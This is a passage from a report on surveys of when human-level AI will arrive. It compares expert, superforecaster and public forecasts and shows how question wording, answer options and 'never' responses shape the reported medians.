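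In the first four waves, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress than experts wherever the two groups differed. But by wave 8, in spring 2026, they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

### Expected impact since 2025

The institute repeated one Wave 1 question in Wave 8, about nine months later. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Respondents divided 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute calculated the average level from their answers. It compared only people who had answered both times.

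| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public started lowest and moved least, so the gaps grew. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. In ESPAI, researchers have instead been moving towards the early dates that the public gives in polls. Specialists have raised their expectations in both series, but in this one they started above the public and so moved further from it.

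None of these shifts is large. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The direction of a change is more informative than its size because the levels are ranks, and the step from 8 to 9 may not be as big as the step from 7 to 8.

The public was also less hopeful about AI. 42% expected it to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. This group expected slower progress and was less hopeful, unlike respondents in the American polls, who gave early dates but were still wary of AI.

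### An eight-hour survey about the economy

A second panel study comes closer to asking the public about human-level AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 401 members of the US public, 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. The public group came from CloudResearch Connect and earned $30 to $40 each. Karger and colleagues did not weight the public group's answers, and they say the results describe the people recruited rather than the population.

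Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, writes books of prize-winning quality, and can help in any home or factory.

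An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. Whether anyone had adopted it didn't matter.

The rapid scenario overlaps with several definitions of human-level AI. On average, the public gave it an 18.1% chance, compared with 14.0% among economists and 12.6% among superforecasters. As in the polls, the public expected more than the specialists, but the gap here is only four to six percentage points. The public also gave the slow scenario slightly more weight than economists did (40.8% against 38.6%) and the moderate one less, so its higher figure for the rapid scenario doesn't simply reflect enthusiasm.

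An 18% chance by 2030 is far below what other Americans have said. The median answer in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey was 54% by 2028. The polls from 2023 and 2024 show no sign that people became more cautious in between, and differences in the task or the respondents seem more likely to explain the gap. These respondents had read a page of specific feats, some of them physical, and had to divide 100% among three futures. They had also chosen to spend a working day on a survey. The study can't separate the effects of the task and the respondents.

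Members of the public disagreed with one another more than the group as a whole disagreed with economists. The middle half of the public's answers for the rapid scenario ran from 5% to 25%.

The public's forecasts for the economy were close to the economists'. For the five years leading to 2030, the public's median forecast for annual growth was 2.4%, and the economists' was 2.5%. The groups differed more when they had to assume rapid AI progress. In that case, the public expected growth of 4.5% a year by 2050, economists expected 3.5%, and people working in AI expected 5.3%. Yet the public expected fewer people to leave the workforce than economists did. Under the same assumption, its median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 was 57.7%, compared with 55.0% among economists. The actual share in January 2025 was 62.6%.

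### Forecasting what a panel will say

Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match for 2030. A similar question format in the first LEAP wave led to a dispute.

In that wave, respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. For rapid progress, the experts' average answer was 23% and the public's was 26%. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the probability of the rapid scenario. The result was one of the few in which the public seemed to expect more progress than experts did.

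The survey asked what share of panellists will give the answer "rapid". A footnote in the paper described the question as asking for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the main text presented the result as the chance that progress will be rapid. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail.

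The difference can be large. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of rapid progress is p. If progress is rapid, she expects a share a of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, she expects a share b to say so anyway. Her average expectation for the share is then:

S = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This answer would also give her the best expected score, because LEAP penalises the square of each error. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and sets a at 80% and b at 10%, she should answer 24%. The reported 23% would imply a 4% chance of rapid progress if a is 90% and b is 20%, and a 33% chance if a is 60% and b is 5%.

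As titotal points out, few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Many people may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead, in which case the original report was close to right about them, by accident. Nobody can tell how many did, and titotal thinks members of the public were especially unlikely to have read the question correctly. The three-point difference between the public and the experts is therefore unreliable.

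The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results. But it defended asking experts to predict the panel's vote, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about how rapid progress has been, and that without a vote there would be no agreed outcome against which to score the forecasts. It also argued that a panel's verdict is more trustworthy than any one expert's, and that the error did not change its main findings.

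That last point seems right for the comparison between experts and the public, which rests mostly on questions about measurable quantities. But titotal fairly replies that only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that readers were most likely to quote this one. He suggests asking for people's own probabilities first, then adding a second question that can be scored.

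Bouchard also raised an objection that better wording of the question would not resolve. Even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no scenario to choose, and the ambitious starting point may have raised everyone's expectations. Karger and colleagues' slow scenario is open to the same objection. They told respondents to pick the best overall match even if progress was uneven, which helps someone who expects weak robots and strong software, but not someone who expects little of either.

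The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the central mistake because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, and the institute reports the 80% that way. Only the heading above the result leaves out the vote, saying that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100.

But the answers still combine a belief about when AGI will arrive with a belief about when the panel will recognise it. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. Someone who thinks experts are easily impressed should give a date earlier than when they expect AGI. Arguments over definitions seem more likely to delay a majority than to hurry it, so respondents may expect AGI itself somewhat earlier than 2050 and 2047. A delay of a few years would matter less here than in a question about 2030. LEAP is also a three-year project, so people who answered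 "2050" were forecasting the vote of a panel that may have disbanded long before then.

The dispute does not affect the question about eight-hour tasks, because the answer depends on METR's measurements. That question is the clearest case of the public expecting slower progress than experts.

### How the forecasts have fared

The experts have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests whose results are now known. In Wave 4, LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

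The experts' error looks smaller as a count of problems. According to a comment under the institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems, and each of the leading models had solved one when LEAP surveyed the experts. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The experts were still wrong about the score, but with so few problems, a modest improvement can look like several years of progress.

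The institute found the same tendency in forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. In a paper released in September 2025, it reported that domain experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (the multi-subject exam) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts). This suggests that both groups tend to be cautious when forecasting test scores. Their dates for AGI are not necessarily too late, because a model can improve quickly on an exam and still be unable to do most of a job.

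The institute reported no public forecast alongside either result, so neither shows what the public expects. The question about the longest time horizon in 2026 does allow a comparison. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The model's horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, double the record from less than three weeks earlier. Some respondents may have seen this figure before they answered.

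The public's median of 3 hours was the closest to the May figure, at 6 minutes too low, while the experts' median was 18 minutes too high and the superforecasters' 24 minutes too high. But the question concerns the longest horizon by the end of December, so later models can raise the result but not lower it. If the final result is above 3 hours 12 minutes, the experts' median will be closer than the public's, and if it is above 3 hours 15 minutes, the superforecasters' will be too. Because the medians are only half an hour apart, the groups' final ranking will be weak evidence of who forecasts better.

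No published result yet shows that the public forecasts AI better or worse than experts do. The year when a model can first do eight-hour tasks will be a much stronger test, because the groups' answers are far apart. Any year up to 2033 would be closer to the experts' median than to the public's, and any year before 2029 would be closest to the superforecasters' median.

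## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Surveys of when AI will match humans differ in sample, country, year and wording, so comparing them can't show how much the wording matters. A better test is to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question, as AI Impacts has done with researchers since 2016. No pollster seems to have done this when asking the public for a date for human-level AI. The best available estimates of this effect come from surveys of researchers, questions on related subjects and calculations from published answers.

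### Naming a year or naming a probability

When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, they got later dates by asking how likely a milestone was by a given year than by asking in which year it would reach a given probability. In 2023, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2057 under the first wording and by 2040 under the second. The headline date of 2047 combines answers to both.

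Most polls ask the public for a year, which is closer to the fixed-probability form, so 2040 is the fairer expert date to compare with the public's answers. Using 2040 cuts the 2023 gap between researchers and the American public from 19 years to 12 for the AIMS date for human-level AI, and from 18 to 11 for the Public First date. The correction is rough because neither poll named a probability.

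The public seems to react to the format much as researchers do, judging by a study of subjective experience in AI in which Dreksler and colleagues used both forms. In the fixed-year group, the public's median estimate of the chance of such AI was 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2078, 28 years later than the 2050 date that the other group gave for a 50% chance. The straight line is a crude assumption, but for the two groups to agree, the chance would have to rise by 20 points in the 16 years after 2034 and by only 10 points in the next 50. The same calculation for the researchers gives 2071, 21 years later than the date given by researchers in the other group.

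One likely cause is that people who had to name years could not register any doubt that machines would ever have feelings.

### The answers on offer

In Public First's 2023 US poll, 17% answered "don't know". Leaving them out gives a median date of about 2029. Counting them as later than every date, alongside "never", moves the median to about 2036. The second method is too extreme, because these people may have had no view, but it shows that the handling of "don't know" answers can shift the median by up to seven years.

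If a questionnaire has no "don't know" option, people without a view have to pick another answer. Many AIMS respondents probably did this when asked to predict when sentient AI would arrive.

Offering an "already exists" option does not necessarily make the median date earlier, because a median depends only on the order of the answers. If the 28% of Americans who chose "already" had instead picked the nearest band, 2023–2029, the median would have been the same. Leaving the option out would change the median only if it changed how people read the question. People who see only future dates may conclude that the pollster means a more impressive machine than any that exists. That may have happened in Sweden, where the list had no "already" option and fewer than 1% chose "less than 1 year".

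The share answering "never" also depends on how the questionnaire presents that option. The yes-or-no step in the Swedish survey may account for part of the gap between the 9% of Americans and the 72% of Swedes who gave that answer.

### What dropping "never" does to a median

If a share *n* of respondents say "never" and the analyst leaves them out, the reported median is the date by which half of the remaining respondents expect the event. That half is only (1 − *n*)/2 of the whole sample.

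| Share answering "never" | Share of the whole sample expecting AI by the reported median |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 72% | 14% |

Dropping the "never" answers removes little from Public First's American poll, where they made up 11% of those from people with an opinion. In Sweden, dropping them gives a median of about 2035, but only one respondent in seven expected machines to do every job by then.

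The same arithmetic applies to a forecast that assumes the event happens, such as the experts' date for AGI in Wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so we multiply the conditional chance by 0.8 to get the overall chance by any given year.

| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
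|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between 50%, which it reaches in 2050, and 75%, which it reaches in 2065, so the date is roughly 2057 or 2058. It could be a year or so earlier, because the chance rises more slowly over time (a 25-point rise takes eleven years at first and then fifteen). Removing the assumption therefore makes the experts' date seven or eight years later.

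This calculation treats the medians as if they were one person's answers, which they may not be. Take three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 2070 | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |

The median answers are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's, and together they imply a 40% chance by 2050. But the median of the three experts' overall chances is only 24%. To get an exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median. Without that, 2057 or 2058 is an approximation, but it is a better guide than 2050 to when experts see even odds.

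LEAP's remaining 20% also covers more outcomes than a "never" answer in a poll. It includes the probability people assigned to AGI arriving after 2100, and the probability that it arrives sooner but the panel disagrees about whether it has.

### Reading something first

Nobody has measured how Public First's opening definition of AI affected the dates people gave. In experiments on other questions, the effect of introductory text has varied widely in size.

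The largest difference comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work on existential risk. College graduates who gave a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell which mattered more. Grace and colleagues cite this as an extreme case and think researchers' training with numbers may make them less susceptible to such effects.

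Adding an example to a question made no visible difference when Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half of them saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, about bias in AI.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) ran a similar test on an unrelated subject, the demolition of the East Wing of the White House. A random half of the sample read a sentence from President Trump praising the project before being asked whether they approved. Approval was 26% in both halves.

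A likely explanation is that wording sways people's answers much less when they already have an opinion than when they have neither an opinion nor a feel for the scale. Few people, for example, ever need to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. A question about when human-level AI will arrive probably falls between these two cases, since everyone understands years but many people have never thought about this date.

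The dates listed as possible answers can influence which one people choose. Toby Walsh's list for his article readers ran to 2100, while the Swedish one ended at "more than 20 years", which presents twenty years as the distant future. Someone with only a vague idea might choose from the middle of either list. Survey researchers call this effect anchoring. No study seems to have measured it for AI dates.

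No one has measured how much people round their answers, but rounding appears to be common. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, for example, the public's median years were 2030, 2050 and 2075. Rounding matters most when a pollster repeats a question, because answers can seem to shift when no one has changed their mind. A person who answers "20 years" in both 2023 and 2026 gives 2043 the first time and 2046 the second, and so seems to expect AI three years later. A person who answers "2050" both times seems to think AI is three years closer.

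### Agreeing with both sides

Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov also asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% | 36% |
| AI will be so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% | 40% |
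| AI will be so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 47% |

The first two predictions are in tension, yet majorities of 61% and 64% thought them likely. Because those shares add up to 125%, at least 25% of the sample must have called both likely, and the overlap could be as high as 61%.

Someone can hold both views without contradiction, because a machine could do every intellectual task as well as a person without surpassing human intelligence. People may also think that intelligence includes abilities that aren't intellectual tasks, such as understanding how a friend feels. Still, the combination is odd, because computers already calculate and search much faster than people, so a machine that could also do everything else as well as a person would be ahead overall. It is harder to explain why at least 24% thought it likely both that AI will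 never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control.

Some of these people probably agreed because they tend to accept any statement put to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Acquiescence would produce a table like this one, with a majority agreeing with every prediction, hopeful or frightening. The first statement is especially easy to accept because it has two parts, and hardly anyone would dispute the part that says AI will continue to improve.

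The answer options may have added to the effect. Yahoo/YouGov offered "not sure" on most of its questions, but not on the five predictions. Just before those, 13% chose it when asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. The most common answer for each of the five predictions was "somewhat likely", a natural choice for someone undecided. The phrase is also vague, so a person who takes it to mean "a real possibility" could apply it to two predictions that can't both come true.

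The Yahoo/YouGov results can't separate acquiescence from these other causes. If as few people as possible called both predictions likely, removing them would leave 36% of the sample who called only the first likely and 39% only the second, a nearly even split. A pollster could test for acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that AI *will* surpass human intelligence. If well over 39% called that likely, some of the 61% had only been agreeing with the statement they were given.

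The first row shows why researchers studying expected dates should be careful with "never" answers. A pollster who asked only about the first prediction could have reported that most Americans think AI will never surpass human intelligence, which would make them look almost as doubtful as Swedes. The same people's answers about the second prediction, given in the same week, could have supported the opposite conclusion.

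### What people mean by "as smart as a human"

The wording can also change which milestone people have in mind. In Public First's 2024 American poll, Dupont and colleagues asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human. Over 40% said it would have to be able to feel emotions, and slightly more said it would have to be conscious. ESPAI's definition of HLMI, by contrast, doesn't mention feelings.

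Counting emotional ability as part of human-level AI should make the public's dates later, because people expect it later than other abilities. Survey respondents tended to think that current AI was good at maths and weak at sounding sympathetic. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* reports a survey in which 1,100 members of the public and 119 experts rated how likely AI was to do various things within ten years, on a scale where a negative figure means unlikely. The public gave 45% to AI that can optimise itself and −4% to AI that can recognise, understand and empathise with emotions. The experts gave 58% and 8%.

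In Public First's survey, 28% of respondents said that an AI as smart as a human already existed. If none of them thought that such an AI must have emotions, then nearly half of the people who didn't require emotions must have believed that it already existed. Some of the 28% may instead have required emotions and believed that chatbots have them, since a fifth of Americans in the main 2023 AIMS survey said that sentient AI already existed. Comparing each person's answers about emotions and timing would show which explanation is closer to the truth. A definition that told people to ignore emotions might make the median date earlier, but the effect would be small if those who require emotions were already giving early dates.

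Dreksler and colleagues provide a measure of how much a small change in the description of an ability can matter. They asked which abilities an AI could have only if it had subjective experience. Some of the abilities came in two versions, one about popularity and one about depth. Their published averages imply these shares of the public:

| Ability | Share who thought it needs subjective experience |
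|---|---|
| Composing a top-40 song | 25% |
| Composing evocative music | 49% |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 28% |
| Writing a complex book | 62% |
| Making a blockbuster film | 28% |
| Making a film that resonates with people | 53% |

Describing a work by its depth instead of its sales raised the share of people who thought that creating it needs a mind that feels by 24 to 34 points. A pollster who illustrated "human-level AI" with a bestseller could therefore get earlier predictions than one who used a complex novel.

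People's view of whether AI has caught up with humans also depends on the ability in question. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,110 US adult citizens. On questions of fact, 44% thought AI was better than humans and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and on creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. Respondents are therefore more likely to say AI is "already" as smart as humans if they take "smart" to mean knowing facts than if they take it to mean being creative.

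We found no study of what the public takes "AGI" to mean, but several have asked people to describe AI. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), which covers eight countries, one American described a robot or device that performs tasks as well as a human or better, while an Australian could think only of chess programs. The American's definition comes close to making all AI human-level. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) found that younger Americans and those who knew less about AI tended to define it with words like "smart" and "intelligent", while people with long experience of the field used words like "model" and "training". *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) warns that people who worry about AI making decisions may be imagining a more autonomous and general machine than those in use. It suggests giving different respondents different definitions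 and comparing the results, which would be just as useful in surveys that ask when human-level AI will arrive.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the expectations of researchers and the public fairly, a survey would have to question both groups in the same month, using the same definition of human-level AI. The definition should specify whether physical work counts, whether the machine has to beat a typical person or a good professional, and whether it must have feelings. A random half of each group should name years and the other half should give probabilities, to show how the format affects each group's answers. Everyone should be able to answer "already", "never" or "don't know".

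Analysts would then need to rank "never" after every date for both groups, rather than leave it out. If 25% of the public and 10% of researchers answered "never", dropping those answers before taking the medians would compare the date by which 37.5% of the public expected the event with the date by which 45% of researchers did. This would make the public look more confident than it was.

Dreksler and colleagues met most of these conditions, but they asked about subjective experience in AI rather than human-level ability. The Forecasting Research Institute could do something similar for AGI by publishing both of the public's answers from LEAP: the chance of AGI before 2100, and the year they expect it if it happens.

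## Repeated polls before and after ChatGPT

When a pollster repeats a question word for word, a change in the answers is more likely to reflect a real change of mind. No poll found for this report asked the public the same question about the date of human-level AI both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Public First began asking about the date in March 2023. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people.

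Most surveys about AI capture opinion at only one point in time, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). It describes two YouGov series as among the few exceptions, one on workers' fear of automation and the other on whether robots will surpass human intelligence. YouGov did not ask respondents for a year in either series, so any evidence of a change around ChatGPT's release has to come from questions on related subjects.

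### Sentient AI in 2021 and 2023

The AIMS survey comes closest, because it asked about the timing of sentient AI before and after ChatGPT's release. The Sentience Institute asked 1,232 US adults 86 questions in November and December 2021, then asked a separate sample of 1,169 the same questions between April and June 2023. On two individual questions, people expected sentient AI significantly sooner in 2023 than in 2021.

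The change was fairly small on the one timing question for which averages from before and after ChatGPT are available. According to the Sentience Institute, respondents in 2021 gave an average chance of 60% that robots or AIs would be sentient within 100 years. In 2023 the average was 64%. If the chance of sentient AI arriving is the same every year, this roughly means that the time until even odds fell from about 76 years to about 68, or by about a tenth.

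Those dates come from a calculation, not from anyone's forecast. When the 2023 respondents had to name a number of years, their median answer was five, so the two ways of asking gave very different results. Still, the calculation suggests that the public's views shifted only a little.

The share of people who thought that sentient AI already existed was 18% in 2021 and 20% in 2023, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. In 2023, 10% of Americans thought that ChatGPT was sentient. ChatGPT had not been released in 2021, so some of the people who believed then that sentient AI existed may have had a different machine in mind, such as a voice assistant.

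In 2023, the median estimate was five years and 10% said that sentient AI would never exist, but the Sentience Institute's summary gives no matching figures for 2021, so it doesn't show how much either changed. The institute added its questions about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence in a supplementary survey in mid-2023, so there is no 2021 baseline to show whether Americans' estimate of two years for AGI had changed.

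There was also other AI news between the two surveys besides ChatGPT. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine drew wide attention by suggesting that existing AI systems might be sentient. This could have made people expect sentient AI sooner without changing when they expected a machine to match human abilities.

### Robots that outthink people

YouGov's series on robots has much better timing. It offers Americans three statements, and they pick the one they agree with most:

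- Most robots are already more intelligent than humans.
- In the future, robots will be able to overtake humans.
- Robots will never be able to overtake humans.

People can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) lists eleven waves, each with 1,001 to 1,085 adults. The first four took place between January 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The fifth was on 5 January 2023, about five weeks after the release, and the last was on 31 December 2025.

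Those notes to the series give its wording, dates and sample sizes but no percentages, so they don't show which way American opinion moved. Even with the percentages, the series could miss changes in opinion. Each wave has about 1,000 people, so a change of less than roughly four points between waves could be sampling error. The phrase "in the future" also has no date, so someone who expected such robots in 2090 before trying ChatGPT, and in 2030 afterwards, would choose the same statement both times.

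YouGov also runs a British version twice a year, surveying about 2,000 adults each time, according to its *How intelligent Brits think robots are*. Two sets of British results allow a rough comparison. One is from an undated YouGov article that is probably older than ChatGPT, since it discusses Alexa and Siri but no chatbots. The other is from TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), a short news item published eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

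| British adults' answer | Earlier article | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are already more intelligent | 21% | At most 13% |
| They will be in the future | 38% | 50% |
| They never will be | 20% | 19% |

The 13% is the share of the 2023 sample that did not choose "will", "never" or "don't know" (18%). TruePublica describes this whole group as people who thought neither statement applied. But if the British question has the same options as the American one, the group must also include everyone who answered "already".

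If these figures are comparable, fewer Britons thought that robots had overtaken people after ChatGPT came out than before, which would be surprising. But the earlier article only paraphrases its question, and a small difference in wording could matter a lot, because it is much easier to agree that "robots" have overtaken humans than that "most robots" have. The share answering "never" should depend less on the wording, and it stayed at about one in five. These results therefore give no sign that ChatGPT changed the minds of many people who thought machines would never overtake humans.

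Some respondents may not have thought of ChatGPT. In the earlier article, 61% of Britons counted driverless cars and automatic vacuum cleaners as robots, but only 49% counted machines that provide companionship, such as Alexa or Siri. People who picture a vacuum cleaner when asked about robots have little reason to change their answer because of ChatGPT.

### The year in which ChatGPT use spread

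Public First asked about the relevant milestone, an AI as smart as a human, but it conducted both of its polls after ChatGPT's release, so they can show only whether expectations kept changing afterward. In the United States, 56% of respondents said in 2023 that such an AI already existed or would exist by the end of the 2030s, and 55% said so in 2024.

Dupont and colleagues report that during that time, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than once rose from 20% to 35%, and the share who had heard of it nearly doubled. But only 13% said they regularly used any such chatbot in 2024, and over 40% of users, on average, had started within the previous three months.

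The polls make a large swing in opinion very unlikely, but using ChatGPT could still have changed some people's expectations while the total stayed flat. If the 2024 sample was about the same size as the 2023 one, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of four points to a rise of two. If becoming a repeat user made a person 13 points more likely to expect human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, and another 15% of the population became repeat users, the total would rise by about two points, which is too small for these polls to detect reliably.

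Two polls a year apart are also too few to show whether Americans kept the same date in mind or kept expecting human-level AI the same number of years away. The second pattern would resemble the Metaculus community's forecasts, in which "weakly general" AI stays about two years away. In the 2023 poll, 14% chose the 2030s, or about 1.4% for each year of the decade. If everybody had moved their date back by one year, about 1.4% would have moved from 2039 to 2040, and the total for dates before 2040 would have fallen from 56% to just under 55%. The total did fall by about that much, but the change is well within sampling error.

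ChatGPT could have shifted public expectations in the four months between its release and March 2023. If so, Public First measured those expectations only after they had changed.

### Is AI already better at thinking?

Another YouGov comparison does span the release. According to the headline of an article that YouGov linked to in early 2026, the share of Americans who rate computers as more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022. That would be a bigger change than any in AIMS. But the headline doesn't include the starting share, and a doubling from 10% to 20% would involve far fewer people than one from 30% to 60%. The doubling would also move the median date only if the people who changed their minds had previously expected such machines later than the median.

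Polls from 2026 show how easily a writer could invent a trend by joining up different questions.

| YouGov poll, 2026 | AI compared with | AI is better | About the same | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–1 June | Humans | 17% | 21% | 43% |
| 16–20 July | The average person | 33% | 25% | 29% |

A change in wording is a far more plausible explanation for the difference between the two polls than a near doubling, in seven weeks, of the share of Americans who think AI outthinks people. In the first poll, YouGov (2026) asked how AI's "thinking and reasoning abilities" compare with those of humans, a word that might suggest people at their best. In the second, YouGov asked for a comparison with the average person, who is easier to beat.

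But the July answers suggest that people don't apply such standards very carefully. When YouGov asked about the average college professor, 30% said AI was better at thinking and 29% said it was worse, almost the same as for the average person. AI did much better against children and some politicians, including Donald Trump (52% better, 19% worse). The difference between the two polls may therefore also be partly due to the rest of the questionnaire, since the July one included many such comparisons, some of them with celebrities.

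In the survey of February and March, 19% of 2,177 adult citizens said that some technology was already more intelligent than people. Another 46% thought this likely to happen eventually, and 23% thought it unlikely. In 2023, 28% told Public First that an AI as smart as a human existed. Being more intelligent than people is a stricter standard than being as smart as a human, so the difference between 28% and 19% does not show that belief fell.

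The polling company Gallup (2026) has repeated a question on this subject and found that Americans increasingly regard AI as comparable to people, but not as better. This shift could affect when people expect human-level AI, because a person who moves from "worse" to "about the same" has moved towards saying that it already exists, even if they would still deny that machines have surpassed people.

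### "Faster than expected" and "too fast"

Polls about the pace of AI are more common than polls about when human-level AI will arrive, but they are not a substitute. Pace polls come in two kinds, which measure different things.

The first kind asks whether AI is developing faster than people expected. In Public First's 2024 poll, 51% of Americans said yes, about a fifth more than a year earlier, which implies about 43% in 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults that March, in which 51% said the pace was faster than they had expected, 38% said it was about what they had expected, and 8% said it was slower. The two organisations sampled people differently and may have worded the question differently, so the matching 51% is not evidence that opinion did not change between 2024 and 2026.

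In Public First's polls, the share of people surprised by how fast AI had improved rose by about eight points, while the share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s stayed the same. Such surprise should in principle lead people to expect human-level AI sooner. Some of the surprised may have thought that it already existed, and so had no date to move earlier. Others may have moved their date from 2080 to 2050, for example, which would not change the end-of-2030s share.

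It is also odd that, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, six times as many Americans said AI was advancing faster than they expected as said it was advancing slower. If people fully adjusted their expectations after each surprise, later surprises should go in both directions. The public may keep underestimating AI, but Quinnipiac University didn't specify when people had formed the expectation, so many may have been comparing 2026 with what they imagined ten years ago. Most people probably never had a particular expectation, and "faster than I expected" may be their way of saying that there is a lot of AI around.

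The second kind of question asks whether AI is developing *too* fast. It measures whether respondents think the pace is good for people, not when they expect human-level AI. Someone who expects it in 2060 can still find the pace too fast because schools and employers need longer than that to prepare, and someone who expects it in 2028 can be delighted. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes a woman in Albuquerque who thinks AI will keep progressing but says "the speed doesn't really bother me".

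That article reports a 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press news agency. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May and June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 1% said too slowly. About 12% of that sample gave none of the three answers, compared with about 1% of AP-NORC's, so YouGov probably made it easier for undecided people not to choose one. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks earlier, 71% said too quickly.

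Party differences suggest that people's views on the pace of AI don't simply reflect when they expect human-level AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with only about half of Republicans. In Public First's 2023 poll, 57% of each party thought that human-level AI already existed or would by the end of the 2030s. The polls are three years apart, so the parties' expected dates may have diverged since.

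In the Economist/YouGov poll, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, but more respondents rated its thinking as worse than a human's than rated it as equal or better.

### Which side closed the gap

The change in researchers' forecasts is much easier to see than the change in the public's. Between the ESPAI surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, the date researchers gave for AI that can do every task moved thirteen years earlier.

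| Question, asked more than once | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: even odds of AI doing every task | 2060 (mid-2022) | 2047 (October 2023) |
| US public: chance of sentient AI within 100 years | 60% (late 2021) | 64% (spring 2023) |
| US public: sentient AI already exists | 18% (late 2021) | 20% (spring 2023) |
| US public: AI as smart as a human exists or will by the end of the 2030s | 56% (2023) | 55% (2024) |

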